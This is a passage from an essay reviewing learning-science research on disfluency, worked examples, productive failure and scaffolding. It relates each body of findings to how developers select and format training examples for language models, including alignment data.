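| Passages, with questions about facts | 300 | 74.7% | 73.2% | 1.5 (−0.9 to 3.9) | 0.07 |
| Longer passages, with questions about concepts | 275 | 37.6% | 37.1% | 0.6 (−1.5 to 2.7) | 0.03 |

Taylor and colleagues treated five percentage points, about one letter grade, as the smallest difference that mattered. Both experiments with passages ruled out a benefit that large, at least on a test given within minutes.

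The effect of disfluency after a longer delay is less certain. Roediger and Karpicke would have missed the benefit of practice tests if they had tested people only after five minutes, and most disfluency experiments also test people soon after they study. Taylor and colleagues mention one experiment, by Weissgerber and Reinhard, in which the benefit of a disfluent font was more pronounced after two weeks. That is a single result, but experiments that test people within an hour of studying cannot rule out a delayed benefit.

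### Effort that doesn't reach the meaning

Bjork's first condition for a desirable difficulty is that it prompts learners to process the material in a way that supports learning. Diemand-Yauman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that met this condition, in which people remembered pairs such as "salt: p_pp_r" better when they had to supply the missing letters. To fill the gaps, a reader has to think of something that goes with salt. A reader who sees "pepper" in grey Comic Sans only has to make out the letters, and has no more reason to think about the word's meaning than if it were in Arial. When psychologists tested both difficulties in one experiment, missing letters clearly improved recall but the hard-to-read font Sans Forgetica didn't.

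Sans Forgetica lowered scores for the word pairs, perhaps because the difficulty did not meet Bjork's second condition, that learners can respond to it successfully. Participants had only a tenth of a second to read two words in broken letters.

Disfluency has had better results with single words. In *A Distributional Response Time Analysis of the Perceptual Disfluency Effect*, Geller, Gomez and colleagues (2025) found that people recognized heavily blurred words better than clear ones on a surprise test, while light blurring did not have the same effect. *Does Sans Forgetica font facilitate word memory?* also reports better recognition of words in that typeface. These results are compatible with the first condition, because working out what a word is may well help someone recognize it later, though it doesn't help them understand a paragraph. Expectations may matter too. In *Is This Going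 to Be on the Test?*, Geller and Peterson found that the effect of Sans Forgetica depended on whether people expected a test.

Complicated sentences are a different kind of obstacle, because the reader has to hold several ideas in mind to understand them. *Challenging the notion of a general disfluency effect* (2026) tested both kinds at once. In the first experiment, 76 students read about biocenoses, which are communities of species that live together. Half read short main clauses averaging 1.5 elements of information per sentence, and the others read the same content in nested clauses averaging 3.7. For example, "Frogs live in the pond. They eat insects" might become "The frogs, which live in the pond, where they eat insects, ...". Half of each group got clean text, and half got text that the researchers had degraded by repeatedly printing and scanning it.

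The complicated sentences lowered scores by a little over half a standard deviation on questions about the text, and by about two-thirds on questions that applied it to new cases. Degraded print made no overall difference to either score, but it improved memory for the text among students who read the simple sentences. A similar pattern appeared in a second experiment, in which 74 students studied a concept map of genetics. This fits the proposal by Pyke and colleagues that added difficulty is more useful when element interactivity is low. I would not rely on this pattern much, since each of the four groups had only about 19 students and both results were only just statistically significant. Degraded print also made students take longer, and in both experiments it did worse on a measure that weighs scores on questions about new cases against study time.

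### Surface difficulty in training data

A language model receives text as tokens, so the font makes no difference to it. The nearest equivalents to a hard-to-read font are long sentences, rare words and complicated grammar. Researchers can measure these features before training starts, so they often use them to estimate how hard a training example is. *Four Quadrants of Difficulty* tested whether these estimates match how hard the examples are for models to learn.

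The task came from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Suppose the first sentence is "A man plays a guitar on stage" and the second is "A man performs for a crowd". The words are simple, but people could reasonably disagree about whether a stage implies a crowd. The study compared four kinds of difficulty:

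| | Without a particular task | On this task |
|---|---|---|
| **For people** | Sentence length, rare words, grammatical complexity, readability, the age at which people learn the words | Disagreement among annotators about the label |
| **For a model** | Perplexity of the text before fine-tuning | Confidence, correctness and loss during fine-tuning |

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. It is e raised to the average loss per token, so if a model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. The study measured disagreement with entropy:

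$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Here p_k is the share of annotators who chose label k. H is 0 if all four annotators agree and ln 2, or about 0.69, if they split two against two.

The researchers fine-tuned BERT-base, RoBERTa-base and GPT-2-base ten times each. At twelve points during training, they recorded each model's performance on 3,647 examples. Their measures included the probability the model gave the correct label, how much that probability varied over training, and how often the model chose the correct label.

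None of the features in the left-hand column had more than a negligible correlation with annotator disagreement or with any measure of how difficult an example was for the models. Perplexity did no better than sentence length. All the features together explained less than 5% of the variation in disagreement and less than 10% of the variation in each measure of model difficulty. Even 10% would correspond to a correlation of only about 0.32 between predicted and actual difficulty. The features mostly didn't correlate with each other either, apart from a few related pairs such as sentence length and grammatical complexity (r = 0.71).

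The two measures in the right-hand column did correlate. When annotators disagreed about a label, the models tended to be less confident, make more mistakes and have a higher loss. On this task, an example seems to be hard because the right answer is debatable, even when the wording is simple.

These results come from one classification task with short sentences, so they may not apply to long documents, where length could matter more. The models are also tiny by current standards, and they chose among three labels instead of writing replies. The study compared different examples, whereas the biocenosis experiment rewrote the same content, so a model might still do worse on a more complicated wording of the same question. The study also measured which examples were hard to learn, not which ones taught the models most.

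Still, the results give developers little reason to treat long sentences, rare words or high perplexity as signs that an alignment example is instructive. Suppose a developer wants a model to stop giving false reassurance about health. One user writes a seventy-word sentence full of drug names to ask where to store the tablets. Another writes, "My mole has changed a bit. That's fine, right?" The second message is short and plain, but a good reply has to withhold the reassurance the user is hoping for without frightening them. A filter that kept only long or high-perplexity prompts would probably keep the first message and discard the second.

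Complicated wording can do more harm in an example's answer than in its prompt, because the model learns the answer's phrasing along with its content. If the answer is "It would be prudent to solicit a dermatological evaluation" instead of "Please get a doctor to look at it", the example teaches the model to write pompously.

A separate reason to include messy prompts is that real users write them. A model should be honest about the mole even if the message is full of typos. This justifies covering the ways people write, but it doesn't make a messy prompt a better lesson in honesty.

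A developer can check whether a prompt's wording makes it difficult by rewriting it in plain language and comparing pass rates. If the model gives a good reply in three of eight attempts at the original and in all eight at the plain version, the wording was probably the problem. If it still succeeds only three times, the difficulty is more likely to be in the judgement the example is meant to teach.

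## Worked examples or problems first: overload and productive failure

Bad print gives students extra work that has nothing to do with the lesson, whereas a student who struggles with an equation is at least working on algebra. But the Australian psychologist John Sweller came to think that beginners learn little from that struggle and should study solved problems first. Manu Kapur, who studies learning at ETH Zurich, found that students understood a new concept better if they had failed at a problem before a teacher explained it. Both can cite many experiments.

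### Solving problems without learning from them

In *Story of a Research Program*, Sweller (2016) traces cognitive load theory to an experiment with number puzzles. Undergraduates had to turn one number into another using only two moves, multiplying by 3 and subtracting 29. For example, to get from 15 to 19 in four moves, you go through 45, 16 and 48. The researchers had chosen the numbers so that every puzzle required alternating the two moves. The students solved nearly all the puzzles, but very few noticed the pattern. Sweller points out that they could have solved a puzzle of any length if someone had told them to alternate.

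Sweller's explanation is that beginners solve problems by searching. They compare their current position with the goal, look for a move that narrows the gap, and repeat. This method, which psychologists call means-ends analysis, is an efficient way to reach an answer, but a beginner has to keep the goal, the current position, the gap and the possible moves in mind at once. That leaves little working memory for noticing what kind of problem it is. A schema is a stored pattern that lets someone recognize a type of problem and the moves it needs. In *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988), Sweller argued that finding an answer and acquiring a schema have too little in common for one to produce the other.

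If searching for a goal causes the trouble, removing the goal should help. In a geometry exercise, students normally have to find one particular angle. Sweller's team asked them to find as many angles as they could, so that they had no target to work backwards from. In *Cognitive Load Theory, Learning Difficulty, and Instructional Design*, Sweller (1994) reports that students in many experiments learned more from such goal-free problems. He adds that these problems may be a poor choice when a task allows a very large number of moves, many of them trivial.

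### One equation for a novice and an expert

Take the equation a/b = c, and suppose a student is learning how to get a on its own. Sweller counts five elements:

1. Multiply the left side by b, which gives ab/b.
2. Do the same to the right side, which gives cb, because the two sides have to stay equal.
3. The equation is now ab/b = cb.
4. On the left, b cancels and leaves a.
5. The equation is now a = cb.

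None of these steps is much use without the others, so the student has to hold all five in mind to understand the method. That is more than the four or so chunks that Cowan estimates working memory can hold. For a student who doesn't know that multiplying a/b by b gives ab/b, the first step becomes two, making six in total. Someone fluent in algebra sees the whole method as a single move, so they only have to hold one chunk in mind.

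The difference matters when the equation gets longer. To solve (a + b)/c = d for a, a novice might start by subtracting b, since b stands right beside a. That gives (a + b)/c − b = d − b, which is true but useless, and the novice has to work out why before trying something else. A worked example prints the solution:

$$\frac{a+b}{c}=d \quad\rightarrow\quad a+b=dc \quad\rightarrow\quad a=dc-b$$

At each arrow, the reader only has to connect two neighbouring expressions with one rule, which is also what they need to learn to solve similar equations.

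Such counts are estimates, because researchers have to assume what a learner already knows. They also depend on the unit chosen. Cognitive load researchers have since counted every symbol in the solution of 3x = 9, an easier equation, and found 15 elements.

### The algebra experiments of 1985

In 1985, Sweller and Cooper reported five experiments on algebra. The first compared Year 9 pupils, Year 11 pupils and university students. Those with more experience remembered equations better and more easily told apart equations that look alike but need different methods. The other four tested whether worked examples could help students gain this knowledge. Students got through worked examples much faster than they could solve the equivalent problems. They then solved similar problems more quickly and with fewer mistakes.

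*The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving* controlled for study time in its fifth experiment. According to Matuschak's notes on the paper, students who had studied examples took about half as long on similar test problems as students who had solved problems, and made about a fifth as many errors. But they had no advantage on test problems that differed even modestly from the examples. If learning includes transfer to new tasks, this was only a partial success. Sweller and Cooper concluded that beginners acquire a few narrow schemas, and may grasp general rules only after a lot of practice with a wider range of problems.

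Worked examples also failed at first in geometry and physics, where Sweller's team found that students learned no more from them than from solving problems. The team took several years to find out why. A geometry solution usually puts the reasoning below a diagram, so a student who reads "angle ABC" has to find that angle in the diagram and then return to the text. Sweller reports that worked examples did better than problem solving once the researchers wrote each statement on the diagram itself. A worked example helps only if it takes less working memory than solving the problem would, and some layouts remove that advantage.

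Worked examples may also look good only because the comparison group got no help. *The worked-example effect* describes a fairer test, which compared a standard Cognitive Tutor, a program that supports students as they solve problems, with a version that began with worked examples and gradually removed them. In the first experiment, students who had the examples learned about as much as the others but needed less time. Compared with good tutoring, examples may therefore save time without increasing what students learn.

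### When guidance gets in the way

A student who can already solve (a + b)/c = d gains nothing from seeing each step, and may even learn less because of it. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, explains it in terms of working memory. Guidance shows beginners what to do when they have no schema for the problem. Advanced learners have the schema, so they have to match the guidance against what they already know, which takes up working memory they could have used to learn something new.

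A 2025 meta-analysis of the effect by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod covered 60 studies with 176 effect sizes and almost 6,000 participants, according to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, a summary for teachers. Learners with little prior knowledge did better with more support (d = 0.505), while those with a lot did better with less (d = −0.428). If scores follow a bell curve, the average novice with more support outscored about 69% of novices with less, and the average advanced learner with less support outscored about 67% of those with more. The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities. Few of the studies were in primary schools.

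These figures are better evidence for the reversal than for its cause. Learning and the Brain also mentions a motivational explanation, that detailed guidance makes advanced students feel they have no freedom. The scores alone may not show which explanation is right, since a bored student and an overloaded one could get the same score. The cause matters for training data because a language model doesn't have to be kept interested, so a motivational effect may not apply to it.

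### Failing before the lesson

Kapur's method, productive failure, has two phases. Students first try to solve a problem that requires a concept they haven't been taught. The teacher then explains the concept, starting from what the students came up with. In *Productive Failure*, Kapur and Roll describe a 2012 experiment with 133 ninth-grade students at a public school in Singapore. The concept was standard deviation. Students saw how many goals each of three footballers had scored per year over 20 years, and had to invent a formula to show which player was the most consistent.

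The researchers designed the numbers so that neither the average nor the range would separate the three players. Each averaged 14 goals a year, with a worst year of 9 and a best year of 19. If a student adds up how much each player's total changed from year to year, the sums are 84 goals for Mike Arwen, 54 for Dave Backhand and 91 for Ivan Right, which makes Arwen look almost as erratic as Right. Their standard deviations are 2.6, 2.4 and 3.4, which put Arwen close to Backhand. The results differ because Arwen's good and bad years alternate, and standard deviation doesn't depend on their order. A student who has tried adding up the changes is well placed to see why that matters.

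Groups in the productive failure condition produced about six solutions each on average, and none found the standard formula. Their teacher then compared the solutions, worked through the formula and gave the students three more problems. The same teacher taught other classes in the usual order, starting with worked examples, each followed by a similar problem for the students to solve. These classes got the problem about the footballers only after they knew the formula. Every class had four 50-minute periods.

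On a test the next day, the students who had failed first did better on questions about why the formula takes the form it does. They also did better on problems about normalization, a related concept the lessons had not covered, and were no worse at calculating a standard deviation. Among the students who had failed first, those who had produced more solutions learned more, though this may only mean that stronger students think of more solutions. The researchers compared whole classes and did not assign students at random, so differences between the classes could account for part of the result.

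*When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (Sinha and Kapur, 2021) combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies. Starting with a problem was better on average than starting with instruction, by g = 0.36 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51), and by 0.37 to 0.58 when the lesson closely followed Kapur's design. Kapur and Roll say the benefit is for understanding and transfer, and that the method is no better than ordinary teaching for procedural fluency. The results favoured instruction first for pupils in grades two to five and for general skills not tied to one subject. After correcting for publication bias, Sinha and Kapur estimated the average effect at 0.87. This is hard to take at face value, because such corrections usually make an effect smaller and this one more than doubled it.

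### Can both findings be right?

Cognitive load researchers replied in 2020 with two randomized experiments at a school in Australia. They objected that many studies of productive failure had changed more than the order of the lesson and the problems, for example by giving the two groups different teachers or different tasks. In their experiments, all the children heard the same 25-minute lesson at the same time. One group worked on problems for 15 minutes before the lesson, and the other worked on the same problems for as long after it. While one group worked, the other read about an unrelated topic.

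The children were about ten years old and had to find the most efficient of several light bulbs. A bulb that takes in 60 joules of energy a second and gives out 6 as light is 10% efficient, while one that takes in 10 and gives out 4 is 40% efficient. Children often just pick the brighter one. The researchers counted eight interacting elements in these problems. In the second experiment, they gave each bulb's heat output instead of its light output, so the children had to subtract first, and the count rose to twelve.

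| Experiment | Children | Delay before the test | Advantage of instruction first, similar problems | Advantage of instruction first, transfer problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight elements | 64 | 6 days | d = 0.56 | d = 0.47 (not statistically significant) |
| Twelve elements | 71 | 1 day | d = 0.57 | d = 0.56 |

The researchers suggested that element interactivity determines whether instruction or a problem should come first. When it is high, beginners should get instruction first because starting with a problem gives them too much to handle. When it is low, starting with a problem may help. This resembles the proposal by Pyke and colleagues to add difficulty only to simple material.

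The evidence for the proposal is thin. The experiments used only complex problems, so they didn't test whether the result reverses with simple ones. In *Comparing alternative sequences of examples and problem-solving tasks*, Chen, Woolcott and Kalyuga compared the two orders at both low and high element interactivity and found no difference at either level. Standard deviation is also hard to reconcile with the proposal. To calculate it, a student has to find the average, subtract it from every value, square the differences, average the squares and take a square root. That is hardly simpler than dividing light by energy, yet the students in Singapore did better when they started with the problem. Perhaps they already knew enough that the task had few elements for them, but without an independent count of the elements, that explanation could fit any result.

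The children's age may explain more. They were ten, and Sinha and Kapur also found that instruction first worked better for that age group. Kapur and Roll suggest that older students are better at judging their own attempts. The tests also differed. The bulb questions mostly required calculations, and Kapur doesn't claim that starting with problems has an advantage for those.

What happened after the problem explains part of the disagreement. The students with the number puzzles never heard the rule, and those who practised algebra unaided got no explanation afterwards that drew on their attempts. Kapur's students always get an explanation, so these results don't contradict his. But the children with the light bulbs also got an explanation afterwards, so an explanation alone is not enough. Loibl, Tillema and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of contrasting cases during problem solving*, found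 that merely delaying instruction did not improve conceptual understanding, and that instruction first was better for procedures. What the teacher does with the failed attempts may matter more than the order. In Singapore, the teacher spent part of the lesson comparing the students' own formulas.

The first task may not have to be a problem. *From problem-solving to sensemaking* (2021) reports on studies in which some students prepared for a lesson with a problem and others with a different activity. Students who started with a problem did better by g = 0.22, but the interval ran from −0.06 to 0.51, so the difference could be due to chance.

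### Learning from someone else's mistakes

A teacher can also steer students towards a failed attempt or supply one. *Problem-Solving Followed by Instruction* (2020), a doctoral thesis from ETH Zurich, found signs that students understood a concept better after prompts that steered them towards flawed solutions than after prompts towards good ones. An erroneous example supplies the failed attempt by showing students a mistake that someone else has made.

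Suppose a textbook shows a student who starts from (a + b)/c = d and writes a/c = d − b. If a is 4, b is 2 and c is 2, then d is 3, and the student's line becomes 2 = 1. The student subtracted b instead of b/c. A reader who sees the line without this explanation may miss the error or even remember the line as correct.

*A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) combined 177 effect sizes from 42 papers that compared erroneous examples with correct ones or with problem-solving. The average benefit was only g = 0.136, which would put the average student who studied erroneous examples at about the 55th percentile of the comparison group. Erroneous examples helped more when the materials explained the error or asked students to explain it themselves.

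### Do models have anything like overload?

In cognitive load theory, new material has to pass through working memory before it can change long-term memory. Kalyuga describes working memory as limiting how much a person's knowledge can change at once. A student who can't follow a proof may learn nothing from it, but will still know last week's algebra. A language model lacks this protection, because training changes its weights even when an example is too hard for it. The learning rate limits the size of each change, but it doesn't depend on whether the example is too hard for the model.

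A model can therefore learn something other than the intended lesson. Suppose a developer wants a model to correct false beliefs about medicine. In 80 of 100 training examples, the user states a false belief and the answer begins with "No". In the other 20, the belief is true and the answer begins with "Yes". If the model knows too little medicine to tell these cases apart, it can only settle on one probability q of beginning with "No". Its average loss on that word is

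$$-0.8\ln q-0.2\ln(1-q)$$

The loss is lowest when q is 0.8, so training would push the model towards saying "No" four times out of five, including to people who are right. The loss would fall from 0.69 at q = 0.5 to 0.50, and the developer might take this as a sign that the model was learning to recognize false beliefs. With enough repetition, the model could also memorize all 100 answers, which would lower the loss further without helping it answer new questions. To check whether the model had learned to recognize false beliefs, the developer could test it on new beliefs, half of them true.

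A training example may fit easily within a model's context length, the number of tokens it can process at once, and still be far too hard for the model. Context length differs from working memory because it measures only the number of tokens, not how familiar they are or how they relate to each other. The equation a/b = c takes up the same few tokens in any model that divides text in the same way, however good the model is at algebra, while for a person it can be five elements or one, depending on how well they know algebra. A list of a thousand names takes up far more context than a two-line moral dilemma but is much easier to deal with. Models can lose track of details in a very long prompt, but most alignment examples are short enough to fit many times over.

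Parameter count, the number of weights in the model, is closer to long-term memory than to working memory, and it doesn't change with the difficulty of the current example. A small model may be unable to learn a subtle distinction, but so may a person with working memory to spare. Cognitive load theory treats long-term memory as practically unlimited and working memory as tiny. In a model, these limits are nearly reversed, because the prompt has plenty of room but everything learned in training must be stored in the same fixed set of weights.

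A model's closest equivalent to overload may be the limit on how much it can calculate before it produces the next token. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers. If the model has to name the most efficient of six light bulbs straight away, it must calculate all six efficiencies in one pass. If it writes down each efficiency first, it can use those results to choose. This is a good reason to include the steps in an example answer. If the answer only names the bulb, a model that can't do the calculations in one pass may learn a shortcut, such as choosing the brightest.

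Extra steps shouldn't burden a stronger model the way Kalyuga describes for advanced students, because training on a step the model already predicts with high confidence changes it very little. But if the model would normally answer in one line, training on long explanations will teach it to write long explanations, including for users who don't want them.

Erroneous examples need more care with models than with students. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate a mistake in an example answer, even if the next sentence explains it. Suppose the mistake is a reply that tells a user to stop taking antidepressants because she feels better. The developer can put that reply in the prompt and train the model only on the explanation of what is wrong with it. If the reply has to stay in the answer, the developer can leave its tokens out of the loss:

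$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_t m_t \ln \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here y_t is the token at position t, y_{<t} is everything before it in the answer, and m_t is 0 for tokens in the bad reply and 1 for the rest. The model can still use the bad reply as context, but training no longer directly raises that reply's probability.

The closest match to productive failure would be a similar arrangement, in which the developer puts the model's failed attempt in the prompt and trains the model on an explanation that refers to it. The students in Singapore remembered their own formulas when the teacher explained the standard one. A model's failed attempt doesn't change its weights, so without the attempt in the prompt, the model would train on the explanation as if it had never tried the problem.

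## Help just beyond what a learner can do alone

Sweller's worked examples help students from the start, while Kapur's teachers help only after students have failed. Lev Vygotsky instead used help to find out what a child would soon be able to do alone. Educators have since turned his zone of proximal development into a rule that tasks should be neither too easy nor too hard, and two papers on language models have borrowed the idea to choose training examples. But the popular rule and one of the papers leave out the help.

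### What Vygotsky claimed

Vygotsky's two children got the same result on a test they took alone, but one got further than the other with help. A test taken alone shows which abilities have already matured, while a child's performance with help can show which are still maturing. Vygotsky therefore expected the two children to progress differently.

Vygotsky also wrote, in a passage that appears in New Learning Online's *Vygotsky on the Zone of Proximal Development*, that development lags behind learning. When a child first masters the four operations of arithmetic, the development that follows has only begun, because the operations become the basis for more complex thinking. A good lesson should therefore develop a child's thinking beyond the skill it teaches.

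In 2003, Seth Chaiklin argued that most educators use the term "zone of proximal development" for something simpler than Vygotsky meant. They assume that every task has its own zone, which a teacher can find by looking for things the learner can do with help. On Chaiklin's reading, Vygotsky's zone concerned a child's development from one age period to the next, and helping the child was a way to detect which mental functions were maturing. Chaiklin suggested using other terms, such as scaffolding, for help with a particular skill.

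The rule "choose tasks of medium difficulty" is even simpler. Suppose a girl gets half of a set of subtraction problems right on her own and misses the rest because she rushes. The set is of medium difficulty for her, but a teacher's explanation might not improve her score at all. The same problems are much too hard for a boy in her class, who gets them all wrong because no one has shown him how to borrow from the tens column. After one demonstration, he gets most of them right.

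### Helping children build a pyramid

In 1976, David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross described how one tutor helped children aged three to five build a pyramid from wooden blocks. They called this kind of help scaffolding. Hendrick points out in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding* that they did not cite Vygotsky. Educators connected scaffolding with his work after a collection of his writings reached Western readers in 1978.

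The younger children needed far more help. According to Coggle's *child psychology topic 4*, a set of student notes on the study, five-year-olds completed more than 75% of the steps unassisted, four-year-olds 50% and three-year-olds 10%. Showing three-year-olds what to do worked 40% of the time, and telling them worked 18% of the time. But the study described only one tutor, so it couldn't show whether her way of helping was better than another.

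Wood (2021), in *The Why?*, gives an example of good help. Two six-year-olds had to decide whether they had enough money for an eraser that cost 18 pence. The boy counted a ten-pence coin as one, got to 14 and said they couldn't afford it. The girl picked up the coin, said "This is 10", and counted on slowly through the pennies to 18. The boy then tried again and did it her way. The next day he could do a range of similar tasks alone. Wood had chosen children who were on the verge of understanding this, and most of the other children were much less skilled helpers than the girl. From one pair, we can't tell how much of the boy's progress came from her help and how much from a task that suited him.

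In 1978, Wood, Heather Wood and David Middleton tested a rule for giving help. The tutor takes more control after the child fails and less after the child succeeds. If "Try putting two together" gets no response, the tutor might point to the right blocks, and if that doesn't work, join them herself. Once the child succeeds, the tutor goes back to general encouragement. Psychologists call this contingent help. The experiment compared it with demonstrations only, verbal instructions only, and a mixture that switched between the two.

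Only 32 children took part, eight for each style of teaching. Hendrick reports effect sizes between 3.25 and 5.69 in favour of contingent help, which are hard to believe for any way of teaching a block puzzle. If scores follow a bell curve, even the lower figure would mean that the average child in the contingent group scored higher than more than 99.9% of the comparison group.

*What it takes to tutor* (Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 285 three-year-olds, randomly assigned to the same four styles. When the children later worked alone, those who had received contingent help did no better than the rest. The tutors were about as accurate as in 1978 (68.9% against 70%), so sloppier tutoring doesn't explain the result. Hendrick adds that the other three styles gave much the same results in both experiments. Only the eight children who received contingent help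 in 1978 stood out, and they had attempted the task far more often than the children in the replication. Chance may have put several keen builders in that small group.

Smit says in Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research* that the study doesn't show scaffolding never works. Three-year-olds may be a poor test, because many struggled to keep their attention on the task. The rule is also vague about timing. A child who sits quietly looking at the blocks might be stuck or might be thinking, and a tutor has to guess which. Wood later wrote that he no longer believed anyone could say in advance how long to let a learner struggle.

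Dutch researchers have also tried contingent help in ordinary classrooms. They coached 17 social studies teachers to find out what students understood before helping them, while 13 other teachers taught the same five lessons on the European Union without coaching. The 768 students, aged 12 to 15, worked in small groups. The coaching raised the share of contingent exchanges from about 50% to about 80%. It also increased the time that groups worked alone between visits from five minutes to ten, probably because a teacher needs time to find out what each group understands.

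More contingent help made no detectable difference on either of two tests. On the multiple-choice test, a pattern appeared only after the researchers adjusted for students' self-reported effort. Contingent help was then better for groups that worked alone for long stretches, and less contingent help was better for groups that saw the teacher often. This evidence is weak because the help may have changed how hard the students worked, in which case adjusting for effort can distort the comparison.

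### Matching the help or matching the task

These results are easier to reconcile if you separate broad adjustments from fine ones. The studies of expertise reversal support a broad adjustment, giving beginners more guidance than advanced learners. There is much less support for adjusting help after every success or failure.

None of the scaffolding experiments tested how hard the task should be. The children with the blocks all had to build the same pyramid, and the Dutch classes all had the same lessons. To test difficulty separately, researchers would have to keep the help constant and randomly assign learners to tasks at different distances from their current level. A study of a computer program that gives struggling students both easier problems and more hints couldn't separate the effects of the two.

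If a task counts as "in the zone" whenever a learner learned something from it with help, then the claim that people learn in the zone is true by definition. To avoid this circular argument, researchers need to measure the zone before teaching, and measure learning separately afterwards.

Suppose Ana and Ben each solve 8 of 20 problems alone. A tester then offers the same two hints on each problem they missed, and Ana's total rises to 15 and Ben's to 9. The tester does this with a few hundred children, then randomly assigns half to lessons on the kinds of problem they solved only with hints and half to lessons on the kinds they still missed. A week later, all the children take a test on new problems without help. The results test whether the zone is a useful guide to what to teach. If it is, the first half should gain more, and children like Ana should gain more than children like Ben, although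 their first scores were the same.

### Estimating a model's ability with ZPD Detector

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ZPD Detector*, look for training examples that are neither too easy nor too hard for a particular language model. They use the simplest form of item response theory, called the Rasch model. It gives each learner an ability θ (not to be confused with a network's weights, which share the symbol) and each question a difficulty b. The chance of a correct answer to question i is

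$$p_i=\sigma(\theta-b_i)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b_i)}}$$

If ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. If ability is one unit higher, it is 73%.

Yang and colleagues measure each question's difficulty by the model's average loss per token on the example answer. If the loss is low but the model's own answer is wrong, they raise the question's difficulty to the dataset average. After rescaling the difficulties, they choose the θ that makes the model's record of right and wrong answers most likely. This is the value at which the chances p add up to the number of questions the model got right. Each question then gets a score of p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half, and the model trains on the questions with the highest scores.

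For example, a model might get three of five questions right, with difficulties ranging from −2 to 2. Its chances of answering each question correctly add up to three when θ is about 0.59.

| Difficulty b | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success p | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Score p(1 − p) | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

If the developer can train on only two questions, the method picks the ones with difficulties of 1 and 0. With these difficulties, it would pick the same two whichever three questions the model had got right.

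The score depends only on the distance between b and θ, so the method in effect chooses examples whose adjusted loss is close to one particular value. That value depends on both the model's accuracy and the rescaling, for which Yang and colleagues specify only "a reasonable value range". If the difficulties are spread evenly from −1 to 1 and the model gets 90% of the questions right, θ is about 2.3. This is above the difficulty of every question in the set, so the method picks the hardest ones.

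Yang and colleagues tested the method on medical exam questions (MedQA), school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and synthetic questions about farming (AgriQA). These are the percentages that one model, Qwen3-8B, got right after training on different tenths of the data:

| Dataset | No training | Easiest tenth | Random tenth | Tenth nearest the model's ability | Hardest tenth | All the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
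| MedQA | 55.2 | 58.8 | 60.0 | 60.6 | 52.2 | 60.9 |
| GSM8K | 41.6 | 81.1 | 89.8 | 91.0 | 87.6 | 90.4 |
| AgriQA | 90.3 | 90.7 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 91.4 | 93.8 |

On all three datasets, training on questions of middling difficulty worked better than training on the easiest or the hardest. On MedQA, training on the hardest questions left the model worse than no training. But a random tenth of the questions, which included every difficulty, came within about a point of the selected tenth on each dataset. Most of the benefit seems to come from not using only easy or only hard questions.

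ZPD Detector's advantage over random selection was small but consistent. Across three models, three datasets and four amounts of data, it scored higher in 35 of 36 comparisons and tied in the other. The median advantage was about 0.7 percentage points, and the largest was 6.3. Yang and colleagues give no error bars, and the scores evidently contain some noise, since Qwen3-8B's result on GSM8K fell from 91.0% to 88.9% when the method selected 15% of the data instead of 10%.

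In the GSM8K experiment, the method's estimate of Qwen3-8B's ability before training may have partly measured how well the model followed the answer format. The model's score rose from 41.6% to about 90% after training on a random tenth of the data. It is unlikely to have learned that much arithmetic from so few problems. More probably, it could already solve most of them and learned to write its answers in the format the test required.

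### Using examples in the prompt as help

Unlike ZPD Detector, *Investigating the Zone of Proximal Development of Language Models for In-Context Learning* (Cui and Sachan, 2025) measures what a model can do with help, in the form of solved examples in the prompt. It divides questions into those the model can answer alone, those it can answer only after seeing examples, and those it can't answer even then. The middle group is the model's zone. This definition can be applied before any training takes place, so it isn't circular as a basis for choosing training data.

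Cui and Sachan tested eight Llama models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on GSM8K and on EZStance, where a model has to classify a text as for, against or neutral towards something. Each prompt with help contained eight examples. Since the best examples for a given question are unknown, they chose them one at a time from a pool of candidates, each time taking the one that most raised the probability of the correct answer.

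Different models could answer largely the same questions alone. On GSM8K, pairs of models shared an average of 84% of these questions, but only 58% of the questions they could answer only with help. Both figures are percentages of the smaller set in each pair. A developer therefore can't assume that one model's zone will suit another.

Help could also make models less accurate. When Cui and Sachan used a common method that picks examples similar to the question, without looking at the answer, accuracy was about 20 points lower than with the best examples. Some models got questions wrong that they had answered correctly without help, which lowered their accuracy on EZStance by up to 18 points.

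To predict the zone for new questions, Cui and Sachan extend the Rasch model with a term for help:

$$P(\text{correct})=\sigma\big(\theta\cdot\alpha-d+g\,\theta^{c}\cdot\alpha^{c}\big)$$

Here d is the question's difficulty, θ is a list of the model's skills, and α is how much the question draws on each skill. The last term adds the model's ability to learn from examples, weighted by how much the question draws on it, and g is 1 when the prompt contains examples and 0 when it doesn't. In the Rasch model, two learners who get the same number right on the same test have the same θ, so Ana and Ben would look identical, but the last term here allows them to differ.

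The predictions were better for mathematics than for opinions. When one question that a model got right with examples was paired with one that it got wrong, the predictions ranked the two correctly 82% of the time on GSM8K and 66% of the time on EZStance. Guessing would give 50% on either dataset.

Cui and Sachan then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They ranked the training questions by how much they expected examples to help and split them into three groups. They trained on the group where they expected examples to help most for two passes, added the next group for two more, and added the last group for the final two. For comparison, they trained the model on the same schedule with the questions in random order. The ranked order gave faster progress and better scores in most cases.

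These scores appear only in a graph, and the GSM8K test had 319 questions, so a small difference there could easily be due to chance. Besides setting the order, the schedule showed the model the first group six times, the second four times and the third twice. Questions in the zone may have helped because they came early, or because the model trained on them more.

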